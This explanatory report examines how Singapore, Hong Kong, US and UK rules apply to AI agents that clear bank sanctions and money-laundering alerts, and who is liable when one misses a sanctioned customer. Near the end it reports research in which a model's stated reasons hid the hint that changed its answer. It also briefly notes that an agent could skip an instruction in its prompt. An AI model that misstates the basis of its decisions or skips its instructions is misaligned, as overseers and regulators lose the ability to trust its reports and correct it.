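The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, explicitly including generative AI and AI agents.

*Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the guidelines' four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk. The first expectation is aimed at the board and senior management, who should set the institution's risk appetite and policies (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for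 Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). Institutions are accountable even if a third party developed or operates the AI (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

The expectations take effect in two stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight, and systems for managing AI risk |
| 7 October 2028 | Controls over the life of each AI system, and the institution's capabilities |

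The second stage matters more for an agent that clears alerts. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) covers the November 2025 draft, which included human oversight among the controls over a system's life cycle. If the final version does the same, a bank could start using such an agent now and have almost two years before MAS expects it to have those controls in place. The bank's existing duties on money laundering and sanctions apply throughout.

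Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are not law, and a bank commits no offence by departing from them. But MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses how risky the bank is.

In the draft, MAS wanted institutions to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Because of the last factor, an agent that closes alerts would need stricter controls than one that only prepares files for investigators, even if both use the same model.

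In March 2026, MAS also published a toolkit with case studies, written by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. A separate white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), is about controlling an agent while it works. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes it as an industry framework for how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight starts, and what the firm records at each decision.

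For sanctions alerts, that could work as follows. When the agent proposes to clear an alert on an $8,000 payment, separate software first checks whether the agent has permission to clear alerts of that size. It then looks for conditions that require a person, such as a missing birth date. Finally, it stores the evidence, the decision and the name of anyone who approved it. Because ordinary software runs these checks, the agent can't skip them, as it could an instruction in its prompt. The software would still allow a wrong clearance if it met every condition.

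When asked whether SAFR could become mandatory, MAS made no commitment and gave no timetable, according to Fintech News Singapore. It plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. The Future of Finance Institute, a new body backed by MAS, began work in November, and its tasks include developing good practices for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*). More specific guidance on agents could therefore arrive before the second stage of the guidelines.

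### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), is encouraging banks to use AI against money laundering. In 2024 it asked them to study whether AI could improve their monitoring of suspicious activity. By June 2026, banks with significant operations in the city had submitted plans for using AI, and a growing number were adopting or exploring it as part of a complete redesign of their anti-money-laundering work, according to HKMA (2026). The regulator wanted banks to keep their plans under review and, when asked, to report progress and new uses. It also arranged a workshop on agentic AI.

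This lets the HKMA learn about an agent before the agent misses something, which its US counterparts may not be able to do. A bank that planned to let an agent clear alerts would be expected to report that as a new use when the HKMA asked for an update, and the HKMA could object then.

Banks can also test a system under the regulator's supervision in the HKMA's generative AI sandbox, which ran its first round in 2025. HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025) introduced a report on the lessons, including how to prepare data, fine-tune models and evaluate their output. In March 2026, four regulators opened an expanded sandbox to securities firms, asset managers, insurers and others, as announced in HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and a successful trial doesn't amount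 to approval of the agent for live use.

Raymond Chan, who heads enforcement and anti-money-laundering work at the HKMA, told a conference in early 2026 that AI applications now sometimes make decisions instead of merely assisting. He warned that if the regulator finds problems with a bank's controls, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused them, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

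Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular to brokers on language models in November 2024. The regulator treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses, and expects a person to check the model's output before the client receives it. The circular's examples of high-risk use do not include alert review. This omission is strange if the aim is to rank uses by their consequences, because a wrongly cleared alert may go unnoticed more easily than bad advice given to a client.

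### One agent under each set of rules

The table compares how each authority's rules would apply to a single case, an agent that clears level-1 alerts without a person's approval. The entries are the most likely readings of the rules, not rulings on actual agents.

| Where | Trade alerts | Money-laundering and sanctions alerts |
|---|---|---|
| US brokers | Allowed, if the whole supervisory system is reasonably designed | Allowed on similar terms |
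| US banks | Covered by the broker rules if a broker in the group runs the surveillance | Allowed, with no set standard for testing |
| United Kingdom | Conditional on an appropriate level of human analysis | Allowed, but larger banks are expected to validate the agent |
| European Union | Conditional on an appropriate level of human analysis | From July 2027, conditional on meaningful human intervention if the clearance decides whether to take on a customer; unclear for most other alerts |
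| Singapore | Allowed, with controls in proportion to the risk, phased in by October 2028 | Same as for trade alerts |
| Hong Kong | Allowed, with no specific rule on alert review | Allowed and encouraged, with progress reported to the regulator on request |

"Allowed" means only that using the agent does not itself break a rule. A bank that lets a payment through to a sanctioned company may still break sanctions law in any of these places.

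Almost everywhere, the largest uncertainty is how much human review is enough. An agent might clear 9,400 of 10,000 alerts while people investigate the other 600 and re-read 300 of those it cleared. People would then have reviewed 9% of the alerts. The bank cannot determine whether that is acceptable from the phrases "an appropriate level of human analysis" or "reasonably designed", and an authority could fairly answer that it depends on which alerts people reviewed.

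The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, called for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance in June 2026 and warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Board can't bind banks directly, so any effect will come through national authorities.

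A bank that works in several of these places could run the same agent everywhere and change only the workflow, so that in Frankfurt, for example, a person clears every alert about a new customer. It would also have to track where each clearance came from. Suppose the agent in New York decides that Alder's owner is not the sanctioned person with the same name, and the bank stores that decision for all its offices. When Alder later applies for an account in Frankfurt, the stored decision prevents a new alert. The employee there approves the account without knowing there was a question about the owner, and the bank has bypassed the human intervention its Frankfurt workflow was meant to provide.

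## Who answers when an automated check misses?

The bank answers first. If a payment reaches a sanctioned person, US and UK authorities can penalise the bank even if its controls were good. Individuals usually face penalties only for their own neglect, recklessness or dishonesty. Suppliers' contracts tend to leave most of the loss with the bank. No regulator appears to have published a penalty for a miss by an AI agent, so the best guides are cases in which people or ordinary software missed something.

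Suppose the US and the UK both add a shipowner to their sanctions lists on a Monday. He already has an account at a bank that must follow both countries' laws. On Tuesday the bank's screening raises an alert because his name is close to the new entry and his birth date matches except that the day and month are swapped. The bank's AI agent comes from a software vendor and runs on another company's language model. It wrongly takes the swapped date to mean that the customer is a different person, and clears the alert, subject to an employee's approval. The employee approves it, along with 399 others that day. On Wednesday the shipowner sends $40,000 (about £30,000) to a company abroad.

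### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, an authority doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. OFAC, the US sanctions office, explains in its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) that a person can often be civilly liable without knowing, or having reason to know, that a payment was prohibited. The UK has had a similar rule since 15 June 2022. Its sanctions office, OFSI, has to show only that a breach more likely than not occurred, according to its *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026). Criminal cases still depend on what someone knew or suspected.

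Could the bank argue that the agent made the decision? Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, consider a similar question about agents that pay with digital currency. Agency law assumes that an agent can consent to act for someone else, and it is unsettled whether software can. These lawyers expect the authorities to ask instead who authorised the payment, controlled it and benefited from it. Here the bank set the agent's permissions, was able to stop the payment, and earned the fee.

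In the closest real case, Bank of America had to answer for both its analysts' errors and a software rule that repeated them. It settled with OFAC for $11.7 million in October 2026 over 475 apparent violations, according to a summary on a specialist website, Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026). Some payments went to or through sanctioned banks because analysts had wrongly cleared alerts. Others went out because the rule automatically released any alert that exactly matched one an analyst had cleared before, so one wrong clearance could release many payments.

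The bank also had to answer for an outside vendor's mistake. For five weeks in 2023, the vendor's error kept changes to OFAC's list out of the bank's screening file, and six payments went through. The bank found the error about a month after another US bank had blocked one of the payments.

The shipowner's payment may pass through another bank, which could also be liable. OFAC says in *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy* that it would not pursue an intermediary bank that had no direct relationship with a company and no reason to know that a sanctioned person owned the company. That wouldn't help the intermediary bank here, because the shipowner's own name is on the list.

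### What are good controls and a prompt report worth?

OFAC first calculates a base penalty under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (1997). These are the base penalties for a single $40,000 payment under the main sanctions statute.

| | Bank reports it first | OFAC learns of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $20,000 | $50,000 |
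| Egregious case | $188,850 | $377,700 |

A case is egregious if it is particularly serious, which depends mainly on whether the bank was reckless and what its managers knew. OFAC may consider an effective compliance program both when it decides whether a case is egregious and when it adjusts the penalty. In this example, the bank saves far more if its case is found non-egregious than if it reports the violation. OFAC generally takes a further 25% to 40% off for substantial cooperation by a bank that did not report first, and up to 25% for a first violation. It can also send a cautionary letter instead of imposing a penalty.

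Missing a customer can cost a bank more than missing a single payment, because each later payment is another violation. If the shipowner sent the same $40,000 in 20 payments of $2,000, the base penalty for an ordinary, unreported case would be $10,000 per payment, or $200,000 in total. If the bank reported all 20 payments first, the total would still be $20,000.

Penalty reductions can be very large. In July 2025 a US company paid $11.8 million for more than 12,000 apparent violations, against a legal maximum of $5.2 billion, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.8 Million Penalty for Years-Long Sanctions Violations*. Bank of America got no reduction from its base penalty. It had known since March 2022 that some payments involved sanctioned banks, but it ran only one narrow review of past payments and gave OFAC incomplete answers. A cooperation discount of 25% to 40% on the whole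 amount would have saved it about $2.9 million to $4.7 million.

In the UK, OFSI rates the severity of a breach and the conduct of whoever committed it. When severity is low, OFSI is likely to issue a private warning if the conduct is mitigating and impose a penalty if it is aggravating. The quality of the bank's controls counts as conduct, so it could determine whether the shipowner's payment leads to a warning or a penalty.

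The maximum penalty for a £30,000 payment is £1 million, because the law allows the greater of £1 million and half the value of the breach. The government plans to raise these limits to £2 million and the full value of the breach, which requires legislation, according to A&O Shearman's *OFSI updates financial sanctions enforcement framework*. OFSI adds any discounts together and takes the total off the baseline penalty: up to 30% for disclosure and cooperation, up to 20% for an agreed early account of the facts, and 20% for settling. Together, these could reduce a baseline penalty of £100,000 to £30,000.

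Bank of Scotland received a 50% penalty reduction for disclosing its sanctions breach, the maximum under the older guidance, according to Mondaq's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet on Sanctions Due Diligence*. To get the same reduction now, a bank also has to settle or provide an early account.

OFSI may tolerate a single failure just after someone is added to the sanctions list. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) infers this from a case in which a payment went out on the day of the listing. OFSI included that payment in the penalty largely because another breach followed a month later. An agent's mistake may be harder to describe as isolated. If the agent misread one swapped birth date, it may have misread others, so the bank should check every similar alert the agent has cleared before it describes the failure to flag the shipowner as a one-off.

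### When the system only has to be reasonable

The duties to monitor transactions and supervise trading work differently. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, lists what a bank must have: internal controls, independent testing, a person responsible for daily compliance, training, and ongoing customer checks. A bank's controls on accounts it holds for foreign banks must be "reasonably designed" to detect and report money laundering. FINRA applies a similar standard to brokers' supervision.

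| | Payment to a sanctioned person | Missed money laundering or insider dealing |
|---|---|---|
| What must the authority show? | A prohibited payment went out | The bank's system was inadequate, or it failed to file a required report |
| Can a sound system prevent liability? | No, but it can reduce the penalty | Often |
| Can the bank be liable before a miss? | Not for a breach of the prohibition | Yes |

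If the agent had instead cleared an alert about an unusual payment by an unlisted customer, the bank could defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent properly and had good reason to trust it. Under sanctions law, the same evidence only helps reduce the penalty.

The more forgiving standard doesn't always lead to smaller penalties. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reports that FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion, including $750 million credited to a separate OCC penalty. The FinCEN fine was about 100 times the OFAC settlement. A weak monitoring program can affect millions of transactions over several years, while the OFAC settlement covered 475.

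### The UK's Senior Managers regime

OFSI can also penalise an officer of the bank, such as a director or manager, who consented to or connived in the breach, or whose neglect led to it. The person who decided that one employee could approve 400 clearances a day might count as an officer, but the employee who approved them probably would not.

The Senior Managers regime, which has applied to UK banks since 2016, makes it easier to identify who answers for a missed check. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and one of them must be responsible for the bank's controls against financial crime. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or stop it.

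The regulator has to prove this. Parliament originally enacted a rule requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped it before it took effect. The regulator must also show that the bank itself broke a requirement, such as the duty to have adequate controls. So the strict liability for the shipowner's payment does not automatically pass to the manager.

To act reasonably in overseeing an agent, the manager would probably need to know which alerts it could clear, to have seen how many known matches it missed in tests, and to have acted on any warnings. A supplier's assurance may not be enough. In 2023, after a failed IT migration at TSB, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that its main supplier was ready. The fine was imposed under a conduct rule with a similar test of reasonableness.

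Until the FCA publishes the guidance that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for, a manager can't know exactly which steps are enough.

### New York's annual certificate

New York's Part 504 requires banks chartered by the state and the New York branches of foreign banks to have a program that monitors transactions for money laundering and another that stops payments OFAC prohibits. It does not cover national banks. Goldman Sachs's main US bank has a New York charter, and Deutsche Bank has a New York branch, so the rule applies to both.

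By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, both programs met the rule's requirements in the previous year. The requirements include:

- testing the sanctions filter from end to end, before and after it goes live
- checking that data reach it completely and accurately
- setting out how staff investigate monitoring alerts and who decides on them

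If a bank let an agent clear alerts without updating those procedures, it would be certifying a description of work its staff no longer did. One wrong clearance doesn't make the certificate false, because the programs only have to be reasonably designed. But an officer who saw the agent miss 5 of 100 planted matches, and signed even though nobody had addressed the problem, would have trouble relying on the phrase "to the best of my knowledge".

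Under the state's first proposal, officers could have faced criminal penalties for an incorrect certificate. The final rule dropped that wording, though other laws on false filings still apply. Robinhood's cryptocurrency business certified compliance when it shouldn't have. In 2022 the company, rather than the person who signed, paid the state a $30 million fine, partly for that certification.

### When do US regulators charge compliance officers?

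Regulators rarely charge compliance officers, and when they do, it is usually for more than a wrong decision on an alert. SEC officials have said the agency mainly charges officers who took part in the misconduct, misled the regulator, or wholly failed to do their job. FINRA said in 2022 that it would charge a chief compliance officer under its supervision rule only if the firm had given the officer supervisory duties and the officer had not carried them out reasonably.

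OFAC's recent cases against individuals concerned their own dealings. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) lists three in 2025, all involving Russian oligarchs or their property, and one in February 2026 against an officer of four Syrian property companies. OFAC has also warned that it may pursue managers who cause violations, particularly if they hide the violations from compliance staff.

The most relevant precedent for agents comes from transaction monitoring. In 2020 FinCEN fined a former risk executive at U.S. Bank $450,000. The bank had capped the number of alerts its software could raise, partly to match the staff available to review them, and the executive had not acted properly on warnings about the cap. A manager who tells an agent to clear enough alerts for a small team to handle the rest would be doing much the same thing as the bank.

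On these precedents, a regulator is unlikely to penalize a compliance officer who tested the agent, reported its misses honestly and was overruled on whether to use it. But a bank can still dismiss the employee who approved the clearance without proving anything to a regulator.

### Can the bank recover its loss from the supplier?

A firm can probably recover only part of its losses from the software vendor. Standard contracts for business software typically exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and promise little about the accuracy of results. An opinion article in American Banker says that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, though it cites no particular contract. Large banks can negotiate better terms.

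Suppose the bank pays the vendor $300,000 a year. The penalty for the shipowner's payment is $50,000, but the bank also spends $1.2 million on lawyers and on re-reading old clearances. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the bank could recover at most $300,000 of its $1.25 million loss. It might recover nothing if the vendor successfully argues that the re-reading was an indirect loss, or that the vendor never promised the agent would make no mistakes.

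The bank would find it harder to recover losses from the language model's developer than from the vendor, because in this example it has no contract with the developer. The vendor does, but its claim against the developer may also be capped.

Enzer and colleagues recommend indemnities, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses, and exceptions to the liability cap for sanctions violations. A contract term requiring a performance test might be more practical. The vendor could promise that each new version will escalate at least 995 of 1,000 planted matches before the bank has to accept it. If the vendor then replaced the version without running the test, it would clearly breach the contract.

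Courts and regulators may also prevent a bank from passing on a penalty. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain Safeway recover a competition fine from its directors and employees. It is less clear whether the same reasoning would apply to a sanctions penalty for a breach that involved no fault.

### What do insurers cover?

Insurance is more likely to cover legal costs than the penalty. The FCA forbids the firms it regulates from insuring against its fines, but they may insure their defence costs. In the US, SEC settlements commonly bar the defendant from claiming a civil penalty back from an insurer. Directors' and officers' insurance may pay a manager's legal costs, depending on the policy.

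Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, according to the American Banker article. This matters less for compliance checks because those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so they would be unlikely to pay for a missed sanctions match anyway. The bank should instead check its professional liability and cyber policies, and ask the insurer in writing whether a wrong decision by an agent counts as a covered error.

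### Records that would support a defence

US rules require a "full and accurate record" of each transaction subject to sanctions regulations, kept for at least ten years. OFAC can bring most civil cases up to ten years after a violation. The rules don't specify what a bank must keep about an agent, but these records would help it explain the shipowner's alert.

| Record | What it could establish |
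|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions | Whether this was the system the bank had tested |
| Alert, customer file and search results | What information the agent had |
| Sanctions list version and loading time | Whether Monday's entry had arrived |
| The agent's assessments, decision and reasons | Where the decision departed from the policy |
| Approver, time spent and what the screen displayed | Whether a person could have noticed the mistake |
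| Test results and reported faults up to that date | Whether the bank had good reason to trust the agent |

The version of the list an agent used can show whether the agent was at fault. On 7 February 2025, technical problems kept the previous day's additions out of Bank of America's screening file, and the bank processed 26 payments for a sanctioned company that day. An agent working from that file would have found no entry for the company.

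Ten years is much longer than most language models stay in service. If the model is open-weight, the bank can keep a copy. Otherwise, it has to run any tests it may need before the developer withdraws that version.

Good records can also count against the bank. OFAC considers whether a bank had reason to know about a violation from readily available information. If the log contained the line "swapped day and month, probably the same man", followed by a clearance, OFAC could conclude that the bank had reason to know, even if nobody there had read the log.

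### Why the agent's reasons may mislead

The agent's logged reason for clearing the shipowner is "birth date conflicts with the list entry". This is useful because anyone can compare the two dates and find that the reason is wrong. But it doesn't prove that the dates caused the decision. The customer file may also have contained a note from a relationship manager calling him a trusted client of 12 years, which could have influenced the agent.

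A language model produces its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. The reasons it gives can therefore influence its decision only if they come first, and even then the note can influence the decision too, whether or not the model mentions it. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

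The bank can test its suspicion by running the saved alert 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent clears the shipowner 45 times with the note and 5 times without, the note almost certainly affects the decision, whatever reasons the agent gave. The bank could then look for other alerts the agent cleared with similar notes in the file. Without such a test, the bank should tell a regulator what the agent wrote and not claim to know why it cleared the alert.

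### Is a named approver a safeguard?

The argument for naming a responsible person is that a committee or policy can appear to provide control when nobody is checking, as the American Banker article warns. Someone who expects to answer for a miss has reason to ask for test results and refuse a bad update. Regulators also need to know whom to question.

The opposing argument is that a person may be named mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because they are blamed when an automated system fails though they had little control over it. The employee who approved the shipowner's clearance fits this description. They had about 72 seconds for each alert, did not choose the model and could not change the daily target. Their approval may also have made the arrangement look safer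 to the managers who designed it.

Both arguments are convincing, but they are about different people. A senior manager who can suspend the agent, hire more reviewers and reject a new version has real control, and the UK regime rightly places responsibility on someone at that level. The employee has much less control, so their name on a clearance is weak evidence of a safeguard. It would be stronger evidence if the employee had time to open the file, could send an alert to level 2 without missing a target, and sometimes did so.
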